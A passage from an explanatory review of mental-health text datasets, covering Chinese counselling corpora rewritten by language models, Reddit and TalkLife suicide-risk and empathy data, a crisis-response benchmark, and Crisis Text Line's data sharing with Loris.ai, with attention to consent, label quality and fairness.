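3. **Instructing the model.** GPT-3.5 receives the question and the answer together. Its instructions are to act as both a psychologist and a dialogue rewriter, keep to the topic, start with the help-seeker, and write at least ten exchanges with the right amount of emotional support. No instruction tells it to keep to the facts of the post.
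4. **Writing both sides.** The man's question might survive as the client's first line. The model has to make up the rest of what he says. It might have him reply, "You're right, my wife and I hardly talk, and I think that's part of it." But he had written that nothing was wrong at home. The volunteer's guess has become his own admission.
5. **Filtering.** A program discards conversations with formatting errors or fewer than five turns. It does not compare the client's lines with the post, so this conversation would pass.

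A published example contains the same kind of change. In *SoulChat*, Chen, Xing and colleagues (2023) took a question from someone whose long-distance boyfriend had become insulting during arguments, and rewrote it twice, once with Qiu and colleagues' prompt and once with their own. The original answer listed several causes, including that the couple rarely talked, but warned that these were only possibilities. In the version from Chen and colleagues' prompt, the client confirms that they rarely talk and says this may be part of the problem, although the poster had said neither of these things.

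In that example, the client's first line under Qiu and colleagues' prompt is the poster's question, word for word. Where this happens in SmileChat, someone might be able to find the public post with a search engine. Qiu and colleagues released SmileChat openly for research, saying that PsyQA's copyright guidelines permit it. Anyone who wants PsyQA itself must still sign the agreement, but researchers can read any of the posters' sentences copied into SmileChat without signing it.

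PsyQA's 56,063 answers produced 55,165 conversations, so filtering removed very little. Because PsyQA has about 2.5 answers per question, the same poster appears in two or three conversations on average and may say different things in each.

### What the real posts contribute

Starting from real posts makes the conversations more varied. Qiu and colleagues compared 500 of these conversations with 500 that GPT-3.5 wrote without a post, counting the distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes). The conversations based on posts had 111,662 distinct pairs. Those without a post had 52,141 when the model received a topic and 32,281 when it did not. The original questions and answers had 120,049, although they contained about a fifth less text.

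The paper also calls the conversations lifelike, but its evidence for this is weaker. The team compared numerical representations of each conversation and its source, and found that the two were close in meaning. This shows that the model kept to the subject, but not that a client would talk that way. SmileChat's conversations average 5.7 turns, and clients write about a third of the text. In 50 real typed sessions that the team collected, the average was 31 turns, and clients wrote nearly two-thirds of the text.

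Those 50 sessions were a good test for MeChat, a chatbot that Qiu and colleagues made by fine-tuning a Chinese model of about six billion parameters on SmileChat. Three professional counsellors read 100 excerpts from the sessions and compared possible next replies. They generally preferred MeChat's replies to those of the same model before fine-tuning, and in 36% of cases they preferred MeChat's reply to the real counsellor's. That is a respectable result for a small model trained on rewritten posts. However, a human counsellor had led the conversation in each excerpt, so the test did not show whether MeChat could lead one itself.

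### SoulChat and its unnamed source

Chen and colleagues followed SmileChat's method on a much larger scale. They had OpenAI's models, almost always GPT-3.5, rewrite 215,813 questions and 619,725 answers as conversations of 8 to 20 rounds. In their prompt, they asked more explicitly for empathy, naming listening, comfort, trust and sincerity among the things a counsellor should offer.

PsyQA has about a tenth as many questions as SoulChat, so SoulChat's questions did not all come from it. The project's web page, South China University of Technology's *SoulChat* (2023), describes an earlier version with over 150,000 questions as 6.7 times the size of PsyQA. Chen and colleagues say that they obtained the questions through "crowdsourcing" and "data outsourcing services". They name no website and do not say whether the contractors wrote the questions or copied real posts. Copying is plausible,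 because the team had studied how people write on common counselling platforms, but this does not prove it. The clients in SoulChat may be real posters or paid writers, and there is no way to tell what any real posters agreed to.

Each of the 2,300,248 samples in the SoulChat dataset is a conversation up to a certain point, with the counsellor's next reply as the text the model learns to produce, so a ten-round conversation can provide ten samples. *AURADIAL* (Zhang, 2025), a paper on a later dataset, lists 258,000 samples for SoulChat, probably because it counts each conversation as one.

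Chen and colleagues filtered for words such as "suicide" and removed any conversation they thought could cause harm. They removed 105,134 samples in all. This makes the data safer to publish, but a model will learn little about answering suicidal people from data that leaves them out. In one conversation in the paper, a 16-year-old girl tells the finished chatbot that she has had suicidal thoughts since she was 14 and once nearly acted on them. The chatbot expresses concern, suggests that her childhood may be the cause, though she has not yet mentioned it, and offers to analyse the reasons with her. In the three exchanges shown, it neither asks whether she is safe now nor tells her where to get help. Chen and colleagues present this as an example of good listening. One conversation cannot prove that the filter caused this response.

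Three psychology experts rated replies from 0 to 2. On SoulChat's own conversations, the fine-tuned model scored 1.84 for empathy, compared with 1.70 for MeChat and 1.62 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored slightly higher for helpfulness, at 1.94 to the fine-tuned model's 1.87. Chen and colleagues suggest that general advice looks helpful without being empathetic, which is a fair reading of the scores. Every model received full marks for safety.

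The team also found in early trials that a model trained only on conversations gave weaker advice. A model trained only on long single answers wrote tediously long replies and did not encourage users to say more. An early version of the dataset therefore combined conversations with long single answers.

The data repository on Hugging Face, *SoulChatCorpus* (2023), has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. But South China University of Technology limits the trained model to non-commercial research.

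### Human replies in efaqa-corpus-zh

efaqa-corpus-zh, also called the Emotional First Aid Dataset, contains 20,000 annotated conversations from 2020, before models were routinely rewriting such text. kandi's *efaqa-corpus-zh*, a directory entry that reproduces the project's description, credits the chatbot developer Chatopera and volunteers, with help from psychology specialists at Stanford, UCLA and Fu Jen Catholic University in Taiwan. The labels cover the type of distress, any psychological disorder and whether there is an emergency. Labelling took about a minute per conversation, which may be enough to sort the data by subject but is hardly enough to diagnose anyone.

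Another directory entry, SourcePulse's *efaqa-corpus-zh*, misleadingly describes the material as counselling sessions. Sun and colleagues say that the dataset's makers copied public conversations from the web and that most of the replies are short and general. Chen and colleagues complain that several people often take part in one conversation and that many replies from ordinary internet users are poor.

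These are serious faults for a developer who wants examples of good counselling. But the help-seekers in efaqa-corpus-zh were real people who could respond to the replies they received. The corpus is probably a better source than SmileChat for studying how people in distress respond to a clumsy or dismissive reply, because the client in SmileChat nearly always agrees and says thank you. Users have to buy a licence certificate to use efaqa-corpus-zh.

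### AuraDial: real questions, synthetic replies

AuraDial has over 300,000 single exchanges and over 90,000 longer conversations. Zhang took most of the opening questions from public Chinese counselling websites, without naming them. Another 3.3% came from SoulChat, and some were translations from a dataset in another language. Models wrote all the replies, in several stages:

- Three Chinese models drafted replies to the questions, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote them to sound warmer. This produced over 30,000 pairs.
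- Zhang used these pairs to train two smaller models, one to invent new questions and one to rewrite replies.
- The two models expanded the collection, so some of AuraDial's questions have no real asker. The paper does not give their share.
- Other models continued some of the exchanges by playing both roles, which means that the client's later messages in the long conversations are synthetic.

Zhang decided against copying counsellors' replies, partly because copying them without a licence would raise ethical and copyright problems. The same objection applies to the help-seekers' questions, which the project did copy. AuraDial's terms allow only non-commercial use and require a data use agreement.

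To test AuraDial, Zhang fine-tuned the same model on it and on each of four other Chinese datasets, then gave each version 100 real questions. Three models compared the replies and picked the AuraDial version's 86% of the time against SoulChat's and 87% against SmileChat's. The AuraDial version did nearly as well against the other two. However, the comparisons with SoulChat and SmileChat are fairer, because Zhang reports taking 30,000 conversations from every dataset but lists only about 3,100 and 1,000 for the other two.

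Even these results probably overstate the advantage. The test involved writing one reply to one post, which is the format of most of AuraDial. AuraDial's replies average 654 characters, compared with about 90 in SoulChat, and the judges may have favoured longer replies. No human rated the replies, and two of the three judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, came from model families that had helped write AuraDial's replies.

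### When datasets share the same posters

Several Chinese datasets draw on the same people who posted on Yixinli. Their posts are the basis of SmileChat, and therefore of MeChat, and also supplied the client profiles for SimPsyDial, a set of 1,000 simulated sessions. Combining PsyQA with SmileChat and SimPsyDial therefore adds a lot of text but hardly any new people. *CPsyCoun* (2024) instead uses 4,700 counselling reports from two other platforms, Yidianling and Psy525.

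Datasets with the same posters share the same mix of topics, heavy on love, family and self-improvement, and leave out the same people, such as those who would never write about their troubles on a website. Because the posters are anonymous, nobody can easily check how many are old, poor or living in the countryside. Datasets with separate sources can have similar gaps. Yixinli blocked unsafe posts, Chen and colleagues removed conversations about suicide, and Zhang used a model to screen out inappropriate questions, so combining the three collections would not fill these gaps.

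Shared posts can also inflate test scores. If a researcher shuffles SmileChat and sets aside a tenth of it for testing, many of the test conversations will start from the same post as a conversation in the training data, and a model can score well by memorizing that conversation. Sun and colleagues seem to have avoided this with PsyQA by keeping all the answers to a question together. Their test set had 1,118 items, which is 5% of the questions.

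Chen and colleagues picked SoulChat's test samples at random and do not say whether they kept the rest of each conversation out of training, so SoulChat's score on its own data could be too high. Its result on SmileChat is more convincing. SoulChat scored 1.90 for empathy there and MeChat scored 1.74, even though MeChat was trained on SmileChat and its training data may have included the test conversations.

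A researcher can prevent most of this by keeping everything made from one post on the same side of the train-test split. Testing on people from somewhere else is better still, and Qiu and colleagues' 50 real sessions would suit this. They are much harder to get than SmileChat, because academic and non-profit researchers need proof of identity, ethics approval and a signed nondisclosure agreement, and companies need a separate licence.

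## Reddit and TalkLife: peer-support posts as research data

Reddit is a website of public forums, called subreddits, dozens of which deal with mental health. TalkLife is a peer-support network where people post about their troubles and other members reply. People seeking help on both sites write to others who may have had the same problem, and most of those who reply have no training. Researchers use the posts to build programs that detect depression or suicide risk, and the replies to study how peers give support.

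### How researchers label people they have never met

A program that learns to detect depression needs examples from people with and without it. Reddit has no medical records, so researchers rely on what users reveal about themselves. The easiest clue is which subreddit someone posts in. *RSD-15K*, a suicide-risk dataset from 2025, draws on Reddit because each subreddit covers one topic.

A stated diagnosis is more specific. A program searches for phrases such as "I have been diagnosed with depression", and people then read the matches and discard any that are not serious. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (Shing, Nair and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a baseball fan who announces a diagnosis of depression because the Red Sox have lost three games in a row. Georgetown University's IR Lab used self-reports to find 9,210 Reddit users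 with depression.

Researchers also need a control group of people without the condition. Georgetown's control group has 107,274 users, matched to the diagnosed ones. CLPsych, a Twitter dataset, matches controls to diagnosed users by apparent age and gender. Without matching, a program might learn to recognise young women, for example, instead of depression.

Matching cannot remove controls who have depression but never mention it. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) cites an estimate that 8.1% of American adults have major depression at any given time. At that rate, about 8,700 of Georgetown's controls would be depressed, almost as many people as are in the diagnosed group, though the true number is unknown. Some of the diagnosed users may have recovered years before they posted.

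### The Maryland suicide-risk dataset

The University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* shows how much work better labels take. Shing and colleagues started with every public Reddit post from January 2008 to August 2015 and found the people who had posted on SuicideWatch, a subreddit for those with suicidal thoughts and those worried about someone else. They then dropped anyone with fewer than ten posts across Reddit, which probably removed many people who had opened an account only to ask for help.

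After exclusions, 11,129 users who had posted on SuicideWatch remained. The current version of the dataset adds 11,129 users who had not. It includes each person's posts from across Reddit, so a researcher can read what someone wrote on unrelated subjects in the days before they first posted on SuicideWatch.

Only some of these users have a risk label. Four volunteer experts in suicide assessment read the SuicideWatch posts of 245 users and rated each person's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. Crowd workers rated 865 users, including these 245. Raters could not lower a rating because of a later post, so someone who said they would kill themselves and then wrote that they had decided against it still counted as severe.

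Shing and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The experts averaged 0.81, which means they disagreed about a fifth as much as they would have by chance. Scores above 0.8 are conventionally considered reliable. The crowd workers reached only 0.55.

Two of the experts had detailed instructions covering the poster's thoughts, feelings, circumstances and access to means. They agreed with each other more closely (0.84) than the two who relied on their own training (0.77). Shing and colleagues plausibly credit the instructions, but with two people in each group, the difference could also come from the individuals.

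The table compares the experts' joint verdict on the 245 users with the crowd workers'.

| Experts' verdict | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (36 users) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low (50) | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 |
| Moderate (115) | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe (44) | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 |

The crowd workers labelled 96 users as being at severe risk, but the experts agreed on only 34 of them. Overestimating risk is probably better than underestimating it for a service that passes flagged posts to a human moderator. But the errors matter to anyone training a model, because most of the labelled users have only a crowd label. The University of Maryland recommends keeping the expert-labelled users for final testing.

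The name of a forum is also a weak label for its posters' suicide risk. All 245 people had posted on SuicideWatch, but the experts judged 86 of them to be at little or no risk. Labelling every poster there as suicidal would be wrong about a third of the time by the experts' standard. Some of the 86 were presumably asking on behalf of a friend or relative.

Even the expert labels are only opinions about posts. Nobody knows which posters went on to attempt suicide, so the high agreement shows that the experts read the posts the same way, not that they were right. Shing and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that psychiatric diagnosis also depends largely on clinicians' judgement. A clinician, however, can ask the patient questions.

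### Looking for risk in unrelated posts

Shing and colleagues also tested whether a program could identify future SuicideWatch posters from what they had written elsewhere on Reddit. They excluded all mental-health forums so that the program couldn't just learn to recognise the topic. The program achieved an F1 score of 0.66 using posts from the week before each person's first post on SuicideWatch.

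Current models would very likely do better. But about half the people in the test were SuicideWatch posters, which would make any method look more useful than it would be on a platform where far fewer users are at risk. Suppose a program flags two-thirds of the people at risk and a third of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, of whom 100 are at risk, it would flag 67 of the 100 and 3,300 other people. A platform that contacted everyone flagged would mostly alarm people who were not at risk.

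### EPITOME: empathy in peers' replies

Other researchers have focused more on the people who answer. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, a scheme for labelling empathy in written replies, and applied it to 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, 7,062 from TalkLife and 3,081 from Reddit.

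EPITOME covers three ways of expressing empathy. A reply scores 0 (none), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on each, so the highest total is 6. The examples below all answer someone who is about to have an anxiety attack. The last two columns show the share of replies that score at least 1 on each.

| Way of expressing empathy | Weak example | Strong example | TalkLife | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: showing warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" | 48% | 34% |
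| Interpretation: showing an understanding of the person's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" | 22% | 47% |
| Exploration: asking about what the person has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" | 27% | 16% |

TalkLife members offered comfort more often, while Reddit users more often put the other person's feelings into words or described a similar experience of their own. Posts on the two sites may differ in length and subject, so this difference does not show that one community is more caring.

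Sharma and colleagues hired eight crowd workers and trained them through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts each. The workers also highlighted the words on which they based each label. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is higher than the roughly 0.60 that earlier studies reported for empathy in face-to-face therapy.

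EPITOME gives a reply that only offers advice a score of zero for empathy. If the man who sits in his parked car posted on TalkLife, "Ring your wife before you leave work" would score zero, though he might find it the most useful reply. EPITOME also records the empathy that an outsider sees in a reply. Sharma and colleagues considered asking help-seekers whether they had felt understood, but thought it difficult and ethically risky.

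The team trained a model on the labels and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges. The average reply scored 1.09 out of 6 for empathy. Supporters did not improve with practice, and their emotional reactions became 36% weaker over three years. Help-seekers were 79% more likely to start following a supporter after a reply with some empathy than after one with none.

Likes were less consistently related to empathy. Strongly empathic replies generally received 45% more likes. However, replies with a strong exploration received 44% fewer likes than those without one, but 47% more answers. Training a chatbot to collect likes might therefore teach it to stop asking questions. These figures are correlations, and people who write warm replies may differ in other ways from those who don't.

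Sharma (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration to Support Mental Health and Well-Being*, reports a randomised trial with 300 TalkLife supporters. About half of them had an AI tool that suggested more empathic wording as they typed. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with the tool 46.9% of the time and those written without it 37.4% of the time. The replies written with the tool scored 1.77 on an automatic empathy scale, compared with 1.48 for the others. The preferences are stronger evidence than the scores, because the tool's training rewarded gains in empathy, presumably measured on a similar scale.

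### Open posts and licensed posts

Sharma and colleagues drew their Reddit posts from a publicly accessible collection of 8 million exchanges across 55 mental-health subreddits. They licensed another 18 million exchanges from TalkLife.

The licence let the team study information that Reddit does not make public, such as whether the help-seeker had liked a reply. However, other researchers would presumably need their own agreement with TalkLife to check the results.

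The paper says that TalkLife consented and that the team removed usernames and other identifying details. It does not say that the people who wrote the posts agreed to the study. In this respect, TalkLife members are in much the same position as Reddit users, although TalkLife can at least decide who receives the data.

### Whose depression the programs recognise

Mental-health datasets rarely record who the posters are. Aguirre and colleagues noted that, according to reviews of the field, no earlier study had checked whether depression detectors worked equally well for different groups. They examined two Twitter datasets built from users' stated diagnoses: CLPsych, with 475 depressed users and as many controls, and Multitask, with 1,400 of each.

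Neither dataset included race, so the team used a program that predicts it from a person's tweets. The program was about 82% accurate in earlier tests, and the team kept only its most confident predictions. They compared the results with the make-up of American Twitter users, adjusted for national rates of depression. Women and White people were over-represented in both datasets. Hispanic people were the most under-represented, and the CLPsych training set had no Hispanic men.

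The detectors' scores varied widely between groups. With CLPsych, the average F1 score was 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of colour, the lowest of any group. With Multitask, it was 0.83 for White men and 0.45 for men of colour. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that detectors perform worse on people of colour in general, but women of colour had the highest score in Multitask, at 0.91, and men of colour did about as well as White women in CLPsych. The groups were small, as the team says, so the safer conclusion is that a detector can score well overall and still do very badly for some group, and that nobody can predict which group without checking.

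Training a detector on equal numbers from each group in Multitask narrowed the gap between men of colour and everyone else, but mostly because the detector did worse on the other groups. The score for men of colour rose only from 0.45 to 0.48, while the score for White men fell from 0.83 to 0.68.

Part of the problem may be that depression is expressed differently across demographic groups. Earlier research had found that depressed users say "I" and "we" more often, but Aguirre and colleagues found no such difference among people of colour in the CLPsych dataset or among men of colour in the Multitask dataset. A detector that relies on these words would miss many depressed users in these groups, however many training examples it had.

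These results may not apply to Reddit, where the same check would be harder. A Reddit account requires only a username and password, so researchers often have no real name or profile to help them work out who is missing.

### The dispute over public posts

The main argument for using these posts is that they could help people clinicians never see. Shing and colleagues note that nearly 124 million Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental-health providers. Posts can also contain things a questionnaire would miss. Maryland Today, a university news site, describes a study of what more than 16,000 Reddit users said had kept them from suicide. Their reasons included the joy of raising a kitten and wanting to know how *Game of Thrones* would end.

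Supporters add that the posts are already public and that Reddit users are anonymous. The University of Maryland's ethics board ruled the university's dataset exempt from full review.

Critics reply that a public post still has an intended audience. Someone who writes on SuicideWatch hopes for an answer from people who have felt the same, and may not know that a stranger will later rate their suicide risk. They also cannot fully withdraw the post once it has been copied. The Maryland data comes from a copy of Reddit made in 2015, so deleting a post from the site in 2016 would not have removed it from the copy.

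Quoting a post word for word is a more immediate danger, because a reader may be able to find the original with a search engine and then see everything else posted under the same username. Aguirre and colleagues followed guidelines from a 2018 paper by Ayers and others on this "reverse identification" of research participants.

A dataset can carry the same risk even if no one quotes from it. The University of Maryland replaced usernames with numbers and used software to remove identifying details from the text, but the dataset's description lists a post ID for every post. If these are Reddit's own IDs, anyone with the data could look up a post that is still online and see who wrote it.

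### What could protect the people who post

The usual way to keep a quotation from being traced to its post is to paraphrase it, as Sharma's thesis does with its examples. A search for the exact words should then fail. Paraphrasing works less well when the facts are distinctive, as they are for the man in the parked car, because a search tool that matches meaning might still find the original post. Researchers can test a paraphrase by searching for it before they publish, and change more details if the post comes up.

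To obtain the full Maryland dataset, researchers must show that an ethics board, not just a supervisor, has approved their project. Three members of a five-person committee, set up with the American Association of Suicidology, then review the application. Georgetown IR Lab asks researchers to sign an agreement not to contact or try to identify anyone in its data. These conditions depend on researchers keeping their word, but they keep the posts away from casual users.

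Stronger privacy can make fairness harder to check. CLPsych's distributors had removed or disguised identifying details, so Aguirre and colleagues had to get permission to reverse the process for some users so that they could compare their guesses about race and gender with the users' names. They could not have done this check if re-identifying users had been impossible.

Asking people to donate their posts avoids much of the dispute. Maryland Today reports that a team at the university has collected donated social-media posts together with answers to symptom questionnaires. The donors have consented, and their answers are a better label than the name of a forum. Shing and colleagues cite a study in which nearly 40% of 5,256 Facebook and Twitter users approached in a hospital emergency department agreed to share their posts and health records. Donated collections will still be much smaller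 than Reddit, and people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

Reddit also limited access to its data interface in 2023. Older collections remain in use, but the Maryland committee can only grant access to its own copy. A researcher or AI developer who wants new posts needs permission under Reddit's current terms.

### A crisis benchmark made from twelve public datasets

Researchers now also use public posts to test chatbots. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, compiled 2,252 messages to find out whether language models recognise a mental-health crisis and respond safely. Each message belongs to one of six types of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or a panic attack, or to a "no crisis" category.

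The messages come from 12 Hugging Face datasets. The paper lists these by name and describes them collectively as counselling transcripts, support-forum posts, synthetic conversations, and exchanges between people and AI. It does not trace each one to the site where people first wrote. One is Amod's collection of counselling questions, which is largely a copy of CounselChat. The largest, *nart-100k-synthetic*, has about 100,000 entries, a third of the total before the team removed duplicates. Its name indicates that a model wrote them.

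The benchmark therefore mixes real help-seekers with invented ones. According to the project's web page, ELLIS Alicante's *Mental Health Crisis Benchmark and Response Evaluation Datasets*, each example comes with information about its source dataset. Anyone who wants to test a chatbot only on real people's words can use this information to remove the obviously synthetic examples, but would still have to investigate the rest.

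Few of the original entries had labels, and those labels were often wrong, so the team discarded them. Four team members, with backgrounds in psychology, mental health and lived experience, labelled 206 messages, and GPT-4o mini labelled the other 2,046. The model's labels matched the human labels slightly better than the human labels matched one another (an average kappa of 0.65 compared with 0.55). This supports using the model, but the disagreement among the human labellers also shows how unclear the categories are. When one person labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time.

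About a quarter of the model-labelled messages concern suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The mix of categories probably reflects the choice of sources more than real life, although Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues say it mirrors real life. One of the sources is a collection of 66,200 entries about suicidal thoughts. Suicide or self-harm came up in only six of the 600 Ash conversations that clinicians read.

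### What the benchmark found

Five models, all since superseded, answered each message three times. GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Harmful answers were rare overall, ranging from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. They were much more common for messages about self-harm, at 1.2% for GPT-5 nano and 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast.

The overall averages overstate the models' safety because 60% of the messages involved no crisis and were easy to answer. GPT-4o mini averaged 4.55 overall but only 3.67 on messages involving suicidal thoughts. Many of its weaker answers gave only a brief apology and general advice to seek help.

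Indirect messages caused some of the worst failures. One user had drafted a farewell letter and asked for a checklist of what else to do before they were "gone". GPT-4o mini responded as if the user were leaving a job, suggesting that they return company property and arrange an exit interview. The message sounds more like a test question than a support-forum post, but the mistake would be just as serious with a real person.

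The exact rates of harm are less certain than the differences between models. GPT-4o mini's grades were within one point of a human's 84% of the time, while two human raters were that close 95% of the time. One point separates a "harmful" answer from a merely "inappropriate" one, so small grading errors could change the rates considerably. GPT-4o mini also graded its own answers, but it does not seem to have favoured them, since it gave them the lowest average of the five models.

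*CRADLE Bench* (2025) takes a more expensive approach, using psychologists and social workers to label social-media posts about several kinds of crisis, including child abuse. Labels like these would be better than a small model's for testing whether a chatbot misses a particular danger, especially in the rarer categories. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' test set has only 21 messages about violent thoughts and 19 about risk-taking.

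ELLIS Alicante shares its benchmark under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. The paper says informed consent did not apply because the team recruited nobody and used only public, de-identified data. The team relied on the people who had uploaded the 12 datasets to remove identifying details, and several of those uploaders are known only by a username. A person whose forum post reached the benchmark through one of these datasets would have no practical way to find out and would not know whom to ask to remove it.

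## Crisis Text Line: messages sent in a crisis

Crisis Text Line is an American nonprofit that offers free support by text message, day and night, to people in crisis. It began in 2013. Trained volunteers answer the texts, and professional staff supervise them in real time. It has held over 10 million conversations in the United States, according to its *Research & Impact* page.

Texters are real clients who write about their own trouble, often when it is at its worst, to one counsellor who can reply. Because both sides type everything, a researcher can read almost exactly what the counsellor read, without the errors found in transcripts of speech. Crisis Text Line does not publish the messages, and outsiders need its permission to study them.

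### What a record holds and who can read it

*Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) describes the data Crisis Text Line keeps. Each transcript comes with timestamps and the texter's area code. After the conversation, the counsellor reports any referrals and the issues that came up, such as bullying or self-harm, and the texter receives an optional survey.

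Crisis Text Line uses these records itself. Its co-founder Nancy Lublin said in a 2015 talk that the words "numbs" and "sleeve" together were a 99% match for cutting, and that software would suggest questions to the counsellor. When too few counsellors are free, a program scans the incoming texts and moves the people at most physical risk to the front of the queue.

In February 2016 the organisation invited academics to apply for access. An announcement on Beth Kanter's website listed three levels of detail: whole conversations, individual texters over time, and single messages. More than 100 teams applied, and 20 got in. The conditions were strict:

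- An ethics board had to approve each project, and both the lead researcher and the university signed a data use agreement.
- Crisis Text Line removed names, addresses and social-media handles, and blurred details such as the name of a university.
- Each team saw only the variables it needed, on a remote computer that blocked copying and exporting.
- Staff checked manuscripts before the researchers sent them to a journal.
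- Projects could not serve a for-profit venture or plan to make money from the results.

The pilot cost about $900,000 and took more staff time than expected. Crisis Text Line then replaced open applications with a few trusted partners and visiting researchers at its own offices. This arrangement protects texters far better than a downloadable file would. But the organisation now chooses who studies it, which could make it hard to investigate whether the service works badly.

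### What successful counsellors did differently

Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied 80,885 conversations that 408 counsellors held between November 2013 and November 2014. The paper doesn't name the service, but it thanks Bob Filbin, then Crisis Text Line's chief data scientist. Stanford's project page confirms the source by directing researchers to request the data from Crisis Text Line. The paper's statement that the dataset "has been released publicly" is therefore misleading.

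After each conversation, the texter was asked, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" Texters answered after only 19.2% of the conversations. Althoff and colleagues counted "better" as a success and the other two answers as failures. Among the specific issues that counsellors recorded most often, success rates ranged from 57% for suicide to 71% for family.

The team compared counsellors instead of single conversations, because even an excellent counsellor will sometimes fail to make a texter feel better. Among the 113 counsellors with more than 15 rated conversations of at least 30 messages, it compared the 40 most successful with the 40 least successful. Success rates ranged from 66% to 86% in the first group and from 42% to 59% in the second. Both groups handled a similar mix of issues.

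To see how counsellors reacted to the same situation, the team found the message in which each texter first explained the problem. A program grouped messages with similar wording, and the team compared the counsellors' replies.

| Counsellor's reply | More successful | Less successful |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Checks understanding ("that sounds like...") | 12.6% | 4.1% |
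| Checks for suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Uses tentative words such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |

The more successful counsellors also repeated less of the texter's wording and used fewer stock replies. Their language differed more between conversations that went well and those that went badly, which suggests that they noticed when a conversation was going badly and adapted.

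Another analysis used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assigns each message to an unseen stage of the conversation. It found five stages: introductions, setting out the problem, exploring it, looking for solutions and saying goodbye. The more successful counsellors got through the second stage faster and spent longer on solutions.

These habits are weak predictors of how any one conversation will end. A program using the counsellor's messages from the first 80% of a conversation predicted the outcome with a score of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the texter's messages raised the score to 0.71.

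The findings are plausible advice for counsellors, but they are correlations. Texters who reached the more successful counsellors wrote slightly longer first explanations, and longer explanations went with better outcomes in general. Luck also affected which counsellors were classed as more successful. A counsellor with 16 rated conversations and a true success rate of 60% would score either at least 75% or below 45% about three times in ten. Feeling better straight after a conversation also does not show that someone was safer a week later.

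### How Loris.ai got the data

In 2016 Crisis Text Line promised researchers and the public on its website that it would never share data for commercial use, adding "Never ever ever." *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* (Reierson, 2024) uses archived web pages and public records to trace what happened next. Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigns to change the organisation's data ethics.

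By late July 2017, the promise had disappeared from the website. That November, Loris.ai was founded as a for-profit company, with Lublin as chief executive of both organisations. In January 2018, Loris.ai received a licence to use Crisis Text Line's de-identified transcripts. It planned to use them, along with Crisis Text Line's training material, to build customer-service software. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in the company.

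Texters received a link to the terms of service before every conversation. The December 2016 terms said that the organisation typically shared data with "trusted researchers" when the results would improve the service for texters. According to Reierson, the terms also gave Crisis Text Line broad control of the data for any purpose. This may have legally permitted sharing data with Loris, but few people who read the passage about researchers would have expected their messages to help a company handle customer complaints.

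Loris received no data after early 2020, but the agreement still existed when Politico reported on it on 28 January 2022. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) describes the public anger that followed. It is an editorial in the journal that had published the paper on the access pilot.

Crisis Text Line at first accused Politico of having "cherry-picked and omitted information", according to Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. It also quoted praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reported EPIC's objection that the quotation came from a 2018 letter about academic sharing, and that the letter was based on a discussion, not a technical review. EPIC (2022) said that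 commercial use of such messages "crosses an ethical line", however well Crisis Text Line had scrubbed them.

Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to both organisations demanding that they stop. Crisis Text Line announced on 31 January that it had ended the arrangement, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. The service asked Loris to delete the data. In March, Carr asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate how the service obtained consent.

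### The defence and its critics

In its defence, Crisis Text Line says it never sold or shared information that identified anyone. Its chief executive, Dena Trujillo (2025), adds in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the relationship with Loris was public. According to Trujillo, it was meant to spread the service's methods for calming people down and perhaps to bring in revenue, but the organisation made no money from it.

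During the affair, Crisis Text Line's *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* also cited the paper by Pisani and colleagues as support for its practices. The paper was poor support because it dealt only with noncommercial research and the pilot ended before Loris existed. It was also not an outside audit, since three of its 13 authors worked for Crisis Text Line and nine sat on the organisation's unpaid advisory panels. The journal published a *Correction* (2024) to the conflict-of-interest statement after Reierson complained that it omitted most of these ties.

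The technology researcher danah boyd (2022) gives a more candid account in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. As a founding board member, boyd voted to create Loris. The board had turned down offers to buy the data outright, and it refused to give Loris full access to Crisis Text Line's systems. Money was a constant worry, partly because large technology companies sent people in crisis to the service while paying it little or nothing.

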